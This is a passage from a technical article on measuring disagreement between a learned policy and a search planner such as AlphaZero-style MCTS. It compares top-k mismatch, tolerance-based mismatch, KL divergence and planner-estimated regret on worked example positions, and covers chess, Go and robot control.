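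Top-k agreement helps predict which errors more training could fix. Miłosz and colleagues' method corrected about 29% of the errors where the solution ranked second, 11% where it ranked third, and none where it ranked sixth or lower. Top-k agreement might therefore help an engineer decide whether to keep training, but it doesn't help determine whether the policy's current action is safe to use.

A third repair is for policies that sample their actions instead of always playing the most probable one. Here the natural quantity is the probability that the sampled action differs from the planner's, which is 1 − P(planner's action). Combining this with a tolerance means adding up the probabilities of all acceptable actions and subtracting the total from 1. The variants give quite different results for the three invented positions:

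| Metric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top actions differ | yes | yes | no |
| Policy's top action is more than 0.02 worse | no | yes | no |
| Planner's action is outside the policy's top two | no | no | no |
| Chance that a sampled action differs | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a sampled action is more than 0.02 worse | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Only the last row treats A as mostly harmless and both B and C as serious. It is the best of these choices for a policy that samples, while the second row suits a policy that always plays its top action.

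Miłosz and colleagues also calculated the probability that each network would find a puzzle's whole solution if it sampled every move. The geometric mean was 0.660 for the original network and 0.222 for the copy trained with an entropy bonus, although the copy's top moves solved slightly more puzzles. They used a geometric mean because it falls sharply when a network gives almost no probability to some of the solutions, which an ordinary average can hide. On the hardest puzzles, a copy trained without an entropy bonus or any other restraint had an ordinary average of 0.60 and a geometric mean of 0.01.

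With sampling, however, the temperature matters again. Lowering it in positions where the outcome was already clear made the original network about 361 Elo stronger in games with sampled moves, without any change to its weights. The metric should therefore use the probabilities the deployed policy samples from, after any temperature adjustment.

### How large should the tolerance be?

*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) uses thinking times to estimate how small a difference between two moves strong chess players can perceive. The paper studies a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, but this estimate comes from about 3,300 moves in ordinary online blitz games by players rated 2,000 or more. Barthelemy used the Stockfish engine to measure the gap between the best and second-best moves in each position. On average, players thought longest when the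 gap was around 10 centipawns (a tenth of a pawn), and thinking time fell as the gap grew beyond that.

Barthelemy models the chance of picking the better of two moves as 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is the gap between their evaluations and Δ₀ reflects how large a gap the player needs to tell moves apart. With Δ₀ at 10 centipawns, a player finds the better move 73% of the time when the gap is 10 centipawns and 99% of the time when it is 50. He assumes larger values of Δ₀ for weaker players, up to 100 centipawns for those rated below 1,400.

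Ten centipawns is thus only a reasonable first guess for a chess tolerance. The peak is broad, and opening moves, which players often make quickly from memory even when the gap is tiny, may have shifted it. More importantly, a difference that experts struggle to see can still affect the result against a strong engine. Centipawns also have to be converted into expected outcomes to fit the 0-to-1 scale used here, and a tenth of a pawn matters more in a level position than in one that is already won.

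The planner's precision limits how small the tolerance can usefully be. In the same study, Stockfish's evaluation of one starting position fell from 0.81 pawns at a search depth of 30 to about 0.5 at a depth of 40, a change three times as large as the suggested tolerance. Some of that shift would cancel when comparing two moves in the same position, but probably not all of it. The repeated searches described in the previous section show how much the gap between two actions varies from one search to another. If the tolerance were smaller than this variation, noise would mostly determine which mismatches were counted.

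The length of the task limits how large the tolerance can be. If a team can accept a total loss of 0.10 over 40 moves, the tolerance must be at most 0.0025 per move to guarantee that total, which may well be finer than the planner can measure. In that case the team can't rely on a tolerance alone and has to add up the losses.

Any single cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to report the mismatch rate at several tolerances, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. This takes no extra searching once the values are available. The mismatches are probably near-ties if the rate drops quickly as the tolerance rises, and serious errors if it stays high. For the three invented positions, with the policy playing its top action, the rate is 2 in 3 at a tolerance of zero, 1 in 3 from 0.01 up to just below 0.30, and zero from there on. The area under the curve of rate against tolerance equals the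 average of the three losses (0.01, 0.30 and 0), which is about 0.103.

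## Measuring divergence between the policy prior and the planner's visits

A tolerance requires action values, but many training logs contain only the policy prior and the visit counts, which are enough to compute a divergence. A divergence also compares the probabilities of every action, so it can detect a policy that ranks the right action first but gives it a low probability, as in position C.

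### Four ways to compare two distributions

With π for the visit distribution and P for the policy prior, the usual measures are:

KL(π ‖ P) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/P(a))

KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/π(a))

total variation = ½ Σ |π(a) − P(a)|

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(π ‖ M) + ½ KL(P ‖ M), where M is the average of π and P

Total variation is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and like total variation it doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. For the three invented positions after 800 simulations, the results are:

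| Position | KL(visits ‖ prior) | KL(prior ‖ visits) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Value lost by the policy's top action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.075 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0 |

All four measures give position A a low score. None clearly separates B, where the policy's top action loses 0.30, from C, where it loses nothing, and KL(prior ‖ visits) is even higher for C than for B.

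The measures differ most when a probability is zero or close to it. An action with no visits adds nothing to KL(visits ‖ prior), because its term is multiplied by a visit share of zero. The same action makes KL(prior ‖ visits) infinite if the policy gives it any probability, and a softmax output always does. Adding a small count to every action avoids the infinity, but the result then depends on that count. For example, if a state has three actions and one of them has a prior of 0.10 but none of the 800 visits, that action's term is 0.44 nats when one visit is added to each action and 0.90 nats when a hundredth of a visit is added.

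A tiny prior causes trouble in the other direction. If the planner gives 90% of its visits to an action whose prior is 0.001, that action's term in KL(visits ‖ prior) is 6.1 nats, and the term grows without limit as the prior approaches zero. A large term is often a useful warning, since the policy would almost never find that action without the planner. But if small probabilities are rounded down to zero when logged, the resulting infinities are only rounding artifacts. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite in all these cases, but they hardly distinguish a prior of 0.01 from one of 0.0001.

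Distillation minimises KL(visits ‖ prior), which penalises a policy heavily for dropping an action that the search visited often, but only lightly for keeping some probability on actions that the search did not visit. Miłosz and colleagues compared the two directions when penalising a chess network for drifting away from its original policy during self-play. The network kept probability on more alternatives when the original policy was the first argument. Swapping the arguments made it concentrate about twice as strongly and lose the hardest puzzle solutions, although the two versions had statistically indistinguishable playing strength.

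KL(visits ‖ prior) is the natural choice for measuring how well distillation worked, because it matches the training loss and stays finite when an action has zero visits. Reports should write out both arguments, because researchers use "forward" and "reverse" for both orders, depending on which distribution they regard as the reference.

### The distribution that the visits approach

Interpreting a divergence of 0.9 nats requires knowing how the search arrives at its visit shares. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that AlphaZero's visits approximately solve an optimisation problem whose solution has a simple form.

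Their derivation starts from the selection score, Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). They define an action's visit share with one extra visit per action, which avoids zeros:

π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

Here |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations so far. Substituting this into the score gives

score = Q(a) + λ · P(a)/π(a), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

As the search goes on, the scores level out. Setting every score equal to a common level, α, and solving for the visit share gives

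π̄(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

The bar distinguishes the exact solution from the visits the search has actually made. The constant α must be larger than every action value and make the shares add up to 1. Only one value meets both conditions, because the sum of the shares falls steadily as α rises. Grill and colleagues prove that α lies between the largest Q + λP and the largest Q + λ, so a program can find it quickly by repeatedly halving that interval. In position B, with λ at 0.05, the interval runs from 0.6125 to 0.65 and α is about 0.614. The visit share of b1 is then 0.05 × 0.70/0.314, or 0.11, and that of b2 is 0.05 × 0.25/0.0142, or 0.88.

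The same distribution also maximises

Σ π̄(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P ‖ π̄)

This is the average value of the chosen actions minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a short proof. The derivative of this expression with respect to π̄(a) is Q(a) + λP(a)/π̄(a), which is the selection score, so AlphaZero's rule sends each simulation to the action where an extra visit raises the objective most. Because the shares must add up to 1, all the scores must be equal at a maximum.

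The penalty uses KL(prior ‖ visits), while the training loss uses KL(visits ‖ prior). If the penalty's arguments were swapped, the solution would be proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which has the same form as the improved policy that Danihelka and colleagues compute from action values.

### More search raises the divergence

The weight λ falls roughly as c/√N. With c at 1.4, it is about 0.05 after 800 simulations and 0.005 after 80,000, so a longer search pays less attention to the prior. How much this matters in a given state depends on the differences in value. For two actions a and b, the formula gives

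π̄(a)/π̄(b) = P(a)/P(b) × (α − Q(b))/(α − Q(a))

If a and b have the same value, the last factor is 1 and their visits keep the proportions of the prior, however long the search runs. If a is the best action and b is worse by a small gap Δ, the last factor is 1 + Δ/(α − Q(a)). Since α − Q(a) is at most λ, it shrinks towards zero as the search goes on, and any fixed gap eventually outweighs the prior.

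In position A, the values of the two good actions, a1 and a2, differ by 0.01. After 800 simulations, α is about 0.041 above the best value, and the 0.01 gap multiplies the odds in favour of a2 by 1.25. After 80,000 simulations, α is only 0.0026 above the best value, and the same gap multiplies the odds by 4.8. The visit shares of a1, a2 and a3 are then about 0.19, 0.81 and 0.001.

In the limit of infinite search, all visits go to the best action and KL(visits ‖ prior) tends to −ln P(best action), which doesn't contain the gap.

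| Simulations | λ | Divergence in A | Divergence in B | Divergence in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 12,800 | 0.0125 | 0.17 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| 80,000 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.20 |

The policy and the action values are the same in every row. With 100 times the simulations, the divergence in position A more than quadruples, although playing a1 still loses only 0.01 in value.

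A more lopsided prior makes the effect stronger. Suppose a state has two actions, and the policy gives 0.95 to one worth 0.60 and 0.05 to one worth 0.61. The divergence is about 0.001 nats after 800 simulations and about 0.97 after 80,000, which is higher than position B's score in the shorter search. It approaches 3.0 as the number of simulations grows. If the two actions had exactly the same value, the divergence would be zero at every budget. So with enough search, a near-tie can have a higher divergence than a serious mistake.

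For this reason, a divergence threshold makes sense only for a fixed simulation budget, which some programs don't have. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela Chess Zero, reports that the program's self-play searches stop once further visits barely change the visit distribution at the root, measured by the gain in KL divergence per visit. Search length therefore varies between positions, and λ varies with it. In match play, the program stops early if no other move can overtake the most-visited one. A monitor should run its own searches with a fixed number of simulations instead of using the ones the program logged.

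If the log contains action values, one can also compute π̄ with the same λ for every state, regardless of the length of the original search. This removes the variation caused by λ, but not the errors in values from shorter searches. The same values can be used to calculate regret directly, so this correction is mainly useful for checking how well distillation worked.

The scale of the values matters as much as the budget. Braun's search uses the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which runs from −1 to 1. Gaps are twice as large on that scale as on a scale from 0 to 1, so his exploration constant of 1.5 has the effect of 0.75 here. Grill and colleagues describe how MuZero rescales the values before each selection so that the lowest in the search tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the values in a tree range from 0.55 to 0.65, a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.10. The divergence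 at the root therefore depends partly on the values deeper in the tree.

### When the visits don't follow the formula

Grill and colleagues show that if the action values never changed, no action's share of visits would differ from π̄ by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), which is about 0.0025 for three actions and 800 simulations. In a real search, the values change and π̄ changes with them immediately, but the visit shares need many more simulations to match it.

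Rounding also distorts visit shares in very short searches. With five simulations, the shares can only be multiples of 0.2, and in a game with 18 actions most actions get no visits. Grill and colleagues tested how much this matters on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, using a scaled-down MuZero and a variant that used π̄ for searching, acting and training. With five simulations per move, the variant learned faster and ended with a much higher score. The two performed comparably at around 24 simulations, and with 50 the variant was only slightly ahead.

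They then tried the changes separately. With five simulations, most of the gain came from using π̄ as the training target. With 50, changing the target made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the visits already approximated π̄ well. For this game, a divergence computed from five simulations would have mostly reflected rounding error, but a few dozen simulations would probably have been enough for a sound measurement.

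Even when the top move and its best alternatives have the same value, the visits usually come out sharper than the prior, according to Wu's notes on the methods in KataGo. The "+1" in the selection rule and the whole-number visit counts cause this. Over many rounds of training, the policy could come to put more and more probability on a move that is no better than the others. KataGo counteracts this by flattening the root prior. In one 2020 run, the temperature was 1.25 early in the game and fell towards 1.1. Some of the divergence between those visits and the network's unflattened prior will come from the flattening.

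The formula also depends on the selection rule. Grill and colleagues analysed a version of UCT, an older rule, with a prior added. Its visits approach a distribution proportional to P(a)/(α − Q(a))², so a worse action loses visits faster as its gap grows. In Gumbel search, as explained earlier, visits mostly reflect a fixed schedule. Frankston and Howard's own search, RMCTS, is more extreme because it assigns simulations in proportion to the prior before any values are available, which lets it evaluate positions in large batches. The divergence between visits and prior would therefore be close to zero in every state, even where the policy was badly wrong. RMCTS computes π̄ from the resulting values and returns it, so π̄ is the distribution to compare with the policy.

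A large visit share doesn't necessarily mean that an action has high value, because it can also come from a high prior. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* reports a rank correlation of only 0.15 between visits and estimated value for root actions in its robot planner's training trees. Actions with very few visits tended to have low value, but beyond about five visits, value no longer rose with visits. The correlation pools actions from many states, and differences between easy and hard states may have weakened it.

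Frankston and Howard give a cleaner example with two slot machines, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%. The search starts with an even prior and never stops visiting the worse machine, whose share of the visits shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. This agrees with the formula, which gives a clearly worse action a share of about λP/Δ. The visits that remain on a bad action late in a search therefore depend more on its prior and the budget than on uncertainty in the planner's estimate.

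### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that total variation is at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. This gives a bound on the value lost. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest action values in a state. Moving a given amount of probability from one action to another can change the average value by at most R times that amount, so

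average value under the visits − average value under the prior ≤ R · √(KL/2)

In position A, R is 0.41, the bound is 0.08, and the actual difference is 0.04. In position B, the bound is 0.27 and the actual difference is 0.19. In position C, the bound is 0.26 and the actual difference is 0.25.

These figures compare a policy that samples its actions with a planner that also samples, in proportion to its visits. A planner in normal use plays its top action. In position C, that action is worth 0.60 and the policy's average is 0.32, so the policy loses 0.28, which is more than the bound of 0.26. The missing part is the value that the planner itself would lose by sampling from its visits. Multiplying π̄(a) by α − Q(a) and adding over all actions gives exactly λ, which means that the average value under π̄ is α − λ. Since α is above the best value, sampling from π̄ loses less than λ. For a search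 that has settled, a safe bound on a sampling policy's loss relative to the planner's best action is therefore

loss ≤ R · √(KL/2) + λ

The bound is too loose to help much in setting a threshold. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.02 when R is 1, the first term alone requires a divergence of no more than 0.0008 nats. Even position A, which is nearly harmless, has a divergence more than ninety times that large. Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, the first term equals R, so the bound no longer rules out any loss. The bound also assumes the planner's values are correct.

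A small divergence doesn't guarantee a small loss if the policy always plays its most probable action. Suppose the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the planner's visit shares are 0.49 and 0.51. The divergence is 0.0008 nats. If both sampled their actions, their expected values could differ by at most 0.02 R, where R is the largest possible difference in value between two actions. But the policy plays the first action every time and the planner plays the second, so the policy could lose as much as R.

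How likely this is depends on the search. Once the visits have settled, the selection rule ties the visit shares to the values. If a is the policy's top action and b is the best action, then

Q(b) − Q(a) = λ · (P(a)/π(a) − P(b)/π(b))

With λ at 0.05, the two actions above differ in value by only 0.004. Reversing two nearly equal probabilities therefore loses little value if the search has settled. It can lose a lot if the search has only just found that b wins and the visits haven't yet shifted, or if the planner chooses by value instead of by visits. In position B, where the visits have settled, the right-hand side gives 0.05 × (6.28 − 0.28), which is the full loss of 0.30.

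Real policies also make serious errors at moderate divergence. Suppose a policy gives 0.50 to the losing move and 0.435 to the winning one, a gap typical of the puzzle errors that Miłosz and colleagues' training corrected, and the planner puts all its visits on the winning move. The divergence is −ln 0.435, or 0.83 nats. Position C has a divergence of 0.84, although the policy's top action there is correct. Any divergence threshold low enough to flag the losing move would therefore also flag position C.

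### Picking training positions by surprise

Developers mostly use prior-visit divergence to choose which positions a network trains on. KataGo's version is called policy surprise weighting. Normally, each fully searched position in a game goes into the training data once. With surprise weighting, KataGo gives every position a starting weight of 0.5 and divides the other half of the total weight among the positions in proportion to the KL divergence between each one's prior and training target. A position with a weight of 1.24 goes in once and has a 24% chance of going in a second time.

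If positions A, B and C were the only three in a game, their weights would be about 0.56, 1.24 and 1.20. Position C would get almost as much extra training as B, which suits this purpose because the policy has plenty to learn from both.

Wu considers the method one of the larger improvements in KataGo's 2020 training run, though his notes don't include a separate measurement of its effect. The surprise figure includes the noise and flattening that KataGo applies to the root prior, and he thinks the raw prior might work very slightly better. KataGo doesn't correct for showing the network surprising positions more often, so the network becomes biased towards rare good moves. Wu argues that this is fairly harmless because the policy only supplies moves for the search to examine. That argument doesn't apply to a policy that plays without search, because nothing checks its moves.

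Braun adapted the idea for chess. His program draws 70% of its training positions according to surprise and 30% uniformly, and it caps surprise at 2.0 so that a few extreme positions can't dominate. If surprise is measured as KL divergence in nats, a search that puts all its visits on one move reaches the cap when the policy gave that move less than about 14%. Braun keeps the uniform share because high surprise can also come from a noisy search or an outdated target. The same two causes would produce false alarms in a monitor that used divergence to trigger escalation.

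Another of Braun's experiments used divergence to decide how long to search each position. He trained an extra network output to predict, for several search budgets, how far the visit distribution would be from that of a deep search. A controller then gave more simulations to positions where this was predicted to reduce the divergence. With about the same average compute, this achieved about 23% of the possible reduction. It was as good as giving every position 1.18 times the standard search, but used 0.967 times the standard compute.

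The networks trained on these searches nevertheless trailed comparable networks with a fixed budget by roughly 60 to 100 Elo in repeated attempts. More than a third of the positions had received about 36% of the normal budget on average, and almost 9% had received only an eighth. Braun suggests that the visits from such short searches stayed close to the network's own prior, and that they agreed well with a deep search because the prior was already accurate, so the network could learn little from them.

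This failure concerns learning and isn't evidence against using the same method for monitoring. The controller did improve the estimate of the planner's answer for a given amount of compute, which is what matters for monitoring. Training targets, however, need to improve the next network, and Braun's result shows that agreement with a deep search is a poor measure of how useful a target is.

### Divergence for continuous actions

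A robot arm's actions are numbers, such as the force on each joint, rather than moves chosen from a list. Many planners for such tasks keep no visit counts and instead output a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a standard deviation for each number.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a common planner of this kind. It draws many random action sequences around its current best guess, simulates each one and keeps the best ones. It then computes a new mean and standard deviation from these, giving more weight to sequences that scored better in simulation. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, samples from the resulting Gaussian, carries out the first action and plans again. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that combine this planner with a learned policy. The policy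 proposes some of the sequences, and its training can include a penalty for diverging from the planner.

For a single number, the divergence between a planner with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁ and a Gaussian policy with mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂ is

KL(planner ‖ policy) = ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / (2s₂²) − ½

If an action consists of several independent numbers, their divergences add up. A robot with six joints and a divergence of 0.05 on each therefore has a total of 0.30, so a threshold chosen for one robot won't suit another with more joints.

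Suppose the planner's Gaussian has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the policy's has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Then KL(planner ‖ policy) is 1.04 nats and KL(policy ‖ planner) is 8.1 nats. If the means were equal, the two figures would still be 0.92 and 6.1, so most of the divergence in both directions comes from the difference in width. That difference has no effect on a policy that always takes its mean action, so for such a policy the difference between the means is more informative to log.

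More planning can inflate this metric too. Extra rounds usually narrow the planner's Gaussian, and KL(planner ‖ policy) grows without limit as s₁ approaches zero. With a list of actions, the KL is only −ln P(best action) when all the visits are on that action. Setting a minimum width for the planner's Gaussian would cap the KL, but the cap would depend on the chosen minimum.

Fitting a Gaussian can also obscure a serious disagreement. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right, the planner's good sequences may cluster around −0.5 and 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. A policy with the same mean and standard deviation would have zero divergence from that Gaussian but would steer straight at the obstacle.

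Another option is to divide each number's range into bins and treat the bins as separate actions. Grill and colleagues did this for simulated robots, with five bins for each of six numbers. They treated the six numbers as independent, which reduced more than 15,000 combinations to 30 entries, and the divergence is again a sum over the six. The bins can represent two clusters, but because the numbers are treated as independent, they can't represent a choice in one number that depends on the choice in another.

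The direction of KL has caused confusion here as well. Serra-Gomez and colleagues penalise KL(policy ‖ planner). They report that an earlier paper by Wang and others describes the opposite direction, but its published code also uses KL(policy ‖ planner), and that the choice of direction notably affects performance. Because a paper and its code can differ in this way, it helps to check the code when reproducing a published divergence.

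Their experiments also suggest that a policy shouldn't necessarily have the smallest possible divergence from its planner. A weight of zero on the penalty trains the policy only to choose actions that its value function rates highly, and a very large weight makes it copy the planner. On difficult simulated control tasks, intermediate weights learned faster and performed better than either extreme. (One problem with a weight of zero is that the policy drifts towards actions the planner rarely tried, where the value estimates are unreliable.)

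Old data can also distort the comparison. Because planning is slow, these systems often store the planner's Gaussians and reuse them later. The stored Gaussians come from many earlier versions of the networks, so together they don't describe any single planner. To address this, Serra-Gomez and colleagues train another network to approximate the planner's distribution and compare the policy with that. This is practical for training, but a measured gap would include the approximating network's own errors. A monitor can avoid both problems by rerunning the current planner on each test state.

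## Estimating regret from the planner's action values

Unlike a mismatch count or a divergence, planner-estimated regret directly measures how much a disagreement hurts performance, in the units of the task.

### Greedy and sampled regret

The formula depends on whether the policy always plays its most probable action or samples from its probabilities:

greedy regret = max Q(a) − Q(most probable action)

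sampled regret = max Q(a) − Σ P(a) Q(a)

In position A, the policy's average value is 0.48 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.564, so the sampled regret is 0.61 − 0.564 = 0.046. About nine tenths of that comes from the bad action a3, which the policy would play one time in ten. The same calculation for all three positions gives:

| Position | Greedy regret | Sampled regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.046 |
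| B | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0.28 |

The choice between greedy and sampled regret matters in position C, where a policy that always plays c1 loses nothing but the same network loses 0.28 on average if it samples. Greedy regret is highest in B, while sampled regret is highest in C. The right version matches how the policy acts when deployed, including any temperature adjustment. Halving the sampling temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers the sampled regret in C from 0.28 to 0.26 but raises it in B from 0.23 to 0.27, because the policy then plays the good action b2 less often.

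### Why regret adds up to the lost return

Regret has a property that the other two metrics lack. If the values are correct, the regrets along the policy's own episodes add up, on average, to exactly what the policy loses by not being the planner. This follows from the performance-difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). With the planner as the comparator, it reads

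J(planner) − J(policy) = Σₜ E[ V(sₜ) − Σ P(a | sₜ) Q(sₜ, a) ]

- J is the expected outcome of a whole episode.
- sₜ is the state at step t of an episode that the policy plays, and E is the average over such episodes.
- Q(s, a) is the expected outcome if the policy takes action a in state s and the planner makes every later decision.
- V(s) is the expected outcome if the planner makes this decision as well.

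If the planner always picks the action with the highest true value, V(s) equals max Q(s, a) and each term is the sampled regret. For a policy that always plays its top action, P puts all its probability on that action and each term is the greedy regret. If the planner picks a worse action than the policy does in some state, the term for that state is negative.

Ross and Bagnell prove the lemma with the same hybrids of policy and expert that gave the bound on mismatches. The lemma is an equality because it keeps the actual cost of each changed decision, which the earlier bound replaced with a ceiling, u.

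Suppose an episode has two decisions. At the first, the planner's action is worth 0.60 and the policy's 0.30, assuming the planner makes any later decisions. The policy's action leads to a second decision, where the planner's action is still worth 0.30 but the policy's is worth 0.10. The regrets are 0.30 and 0.20, and their sum, 0.50, is the difference between the planner's expected outcome of 0.60 and the policy's of 0.10. If the test states had come from the planner's episodes, the second state would never have appeared, and the total might have been only 0.30.

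By the lemma, the regrets sum to the correct total, but a loss may appear at a later state than one would expect. In the example of the short road between two cliffs, the regret is zero at the fork and becomes positive only where the policy steers towards the edge. High regret therefore marks a state where handing over to the planner would help, and that state may come well after the decision that led to trouble.

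The lemma is not specific to games. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) applies it to a model that writes code over several turns, comparing the model with an expert on the states that the model itself reaches.

### Where search values differ from true values

In the lemma, Q is the value of an action when the planner plays out the rest of the episode, running a new search at each step, but the Q in a search tree is an average over the simulations of a single search. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* that such averages estimate the value of a player who chooses actions inside the tree in proportion to their visit counts. Because that player explores, it is usually weaker than a planner that plays the most-visited action.

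In a two-player game, this can make a bad action look better than it is. The opponent moves after the policy's mistake, and every simulation in which the opponent doesn't play the refutation raises the average. The effect is larger when the action has few visits. The weight λ from the previous section limits how much a settled search loses by exploring. With three possible replies and c = 1.4, λ is about 0.05 after 706 visits, roughly the number b2 receives in position B, and about 0.14 after 89 visits, roughly the number b1 receives. The value of b1 could therefore be more inflated than that of b2, and the true regret could be above 0.30.

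A search also assumes that the opponent plays much as the search would. The lemma treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so regret estimated from the search may not match the loss against an opponent who plays differently. The search relies on the network's value estimates, and the policy and the planner may share any systematic errors in them.

### Searching the policy's own action

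Regret requires a value for the policy's action, but when that action is a mistake, it is often among the actions the planner has simulated least. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) explains that UCT explores too little when the goal is to choose one good action. UCT favors actions that yield high rewards during the simulations, so it avoids actions with low estimated values even where simulating them again would improve the final choice. AlphaZero's rule also gives few simulations to actions with low values unless their priors are high.

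The remedy is to force simulations through the policy's action. The simplest way is to run one new search from the state after the policy's action and another from the state after the planner's action, with the same number of simulations in each. Matching the simulation counts also makes the two values contain similar amounts of exploration, so some of the inflation described above should cancel. In a two-player game, both searches start on the opponent's turn, so their values have to be converted back to the original player's perspective.

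Some programs can restrict a search from the original state to the policy's move. According to the documentation on docs.rs, KataGo analysis requests have one option for moves to allow and another for moves to avoid. If only the policy's move is allowed, the search uses its whole budget on that move.

A policy that samples may give dozens of actions nonzero probability, and searching each of them takes a lot of compute. Drawing one action per state from the policy and searching only that action is enough. The regret estimate for any single state is then very noisy, but the average over many states still estimates the average sampled regret.

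An engineer can also estimate regret without search values, as Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe can in training. The engineer could force the policy's action in some games and the planner's in others, let the planner finish each game, and compare the final results. This comes closest to the lemma's definition of Q, but it takes many games. If each game ends in a win or a loss, reducing the standard error of the estimate for one state to 0.01 can take 5,000 games for each of the two actions. The method is therefore better suited to averages over many states than to decisions about a single one.

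### The best of several noisy values

Even if each action value is correct on average, the highest of them is likely to be too high, because an action whose value came out high by luck has a better chance of ranking first. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013), this appears as a general theorem. The maximum of several unbiased estimates is, on average, at least as high as the true maximum. The paper also gives an upper limit for the excess:

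bias ≤ √( (M − 1)/M × sum of the variances )

where M is the number of estimates.

When a state has two equally good actions, the true regret is zero whichever one the policy takes. But if the estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher estimate is on average 0.011 above the true value, so the estimated regret averages 0.011. With ten equally good actions, it averages 0.031. The limits from the formula are 0.02 and 0.06. Over 40 such moves, a perfect policy would appear to lose 0.45 per game with two actions and 1.23 with ten, although the most a player can lose in a game scored from 0 to 1 is 1.

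The usual correction is to use one search to choose the best action and a separate search to score both that action and the policy's. The second search's errors didn't affect the choice, so if all the actions are equally good, the estimated regret averages zero. Some individual estimates will be negative, and they have to stay in the average because rounding them up to zero would bring the bias back.

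The two searches must make different errors, so they need different random seeds or, if the planner is deterministic, perhaps different checkpoints of the network. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a refinement that uses each half of the data once to choose the best action and once to estimate its value, then averages the two results to get a less variable estimate.

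Separate scoring has the opposite bias. The first search sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, and an accurate score for that action is then below the true maximum. In position A, the true greedy regret is 0.010. With standard errors of 0.02 for the two good actions, the ordinary estimate averages about 0.017 and the estimate from separate searches about 0.006. If the gap between the two actions were 0.028, the ordinary estimate would be about 0.002 too high and the separate one more than 0.004 too low. Van Hasselt proves that separate scoring can have the larger bias, and that for most kinds of data no estimator of the maximum is unbiased.

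He cites an experiment on a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. Taking the best result among several settings gave an estimate of 41.7%, and scoring the chosen setting on separate data gave 54.2%.

The downward bias matters less than it might seem, because the lemma compares the policy with the planner, which sometimes picks the wrong action too. If the choosing search has the same settings as the deployed planner, it makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate. The second search then estimates how much the system would gain by handing this decision to the planner, which is the relevant quantity for escalation.

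The ordinary estimate tends to be too high, so it is still useful as a cautious upper figure for someone who wants assurance that a policy loses no more than a certain amount. Someone who wants to show that the policy loses at least a certain amount should use separate searches.

### From visit counts to an interval

A regret of 0.03 might be a real loss or noise from the search, so each estimate needs an interval. Visit counts give a rough one. If, for illustration, the values returned by individual simulations have a standard deviation of 0.30, the estimated value of an action with n visits has a standard error of 0.30/√n.

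After 800 simulations in position B, b1 has about 89 visits and a standard error of 0.032, and b2 has about 706 visits and a standard error of 0.011. The standard error of the difference between their values is √(0.032² + 0.011²), or 0.034. The greedy regret is therefore 0.30 ± 0.07 at the 95% level.

For sampled regret, the best action's value appears twice, once as the maximum and once in the policy's average. Its weight is 1 minus its prior, and the weight of every other action is minus its prior. In position C, the regret is 0.70 Q(c1) − 0.25 Q(c2) − 0.25 Q(c3) − 0.20 Q(c4). Squaring each weight times its standard error, adding the squares and taking the root gives 0.027. The intervals for all three positions are:

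| Position | Greedy regret | 95% interval | Sampled regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| C | 0 | none | 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.33 |

(Greedy regret in C has no interval because the planner's best action and the policy's are the same, so the errors cancel.)

The search clearly shows that the policy's top action in B is a mistake, but it can't show whether the greedy regret in A exceeds a tolerance of 0.02. Narrowing the interval for A's regret to ± 0.01 would take about 6,900 simulations for each of the two actions.

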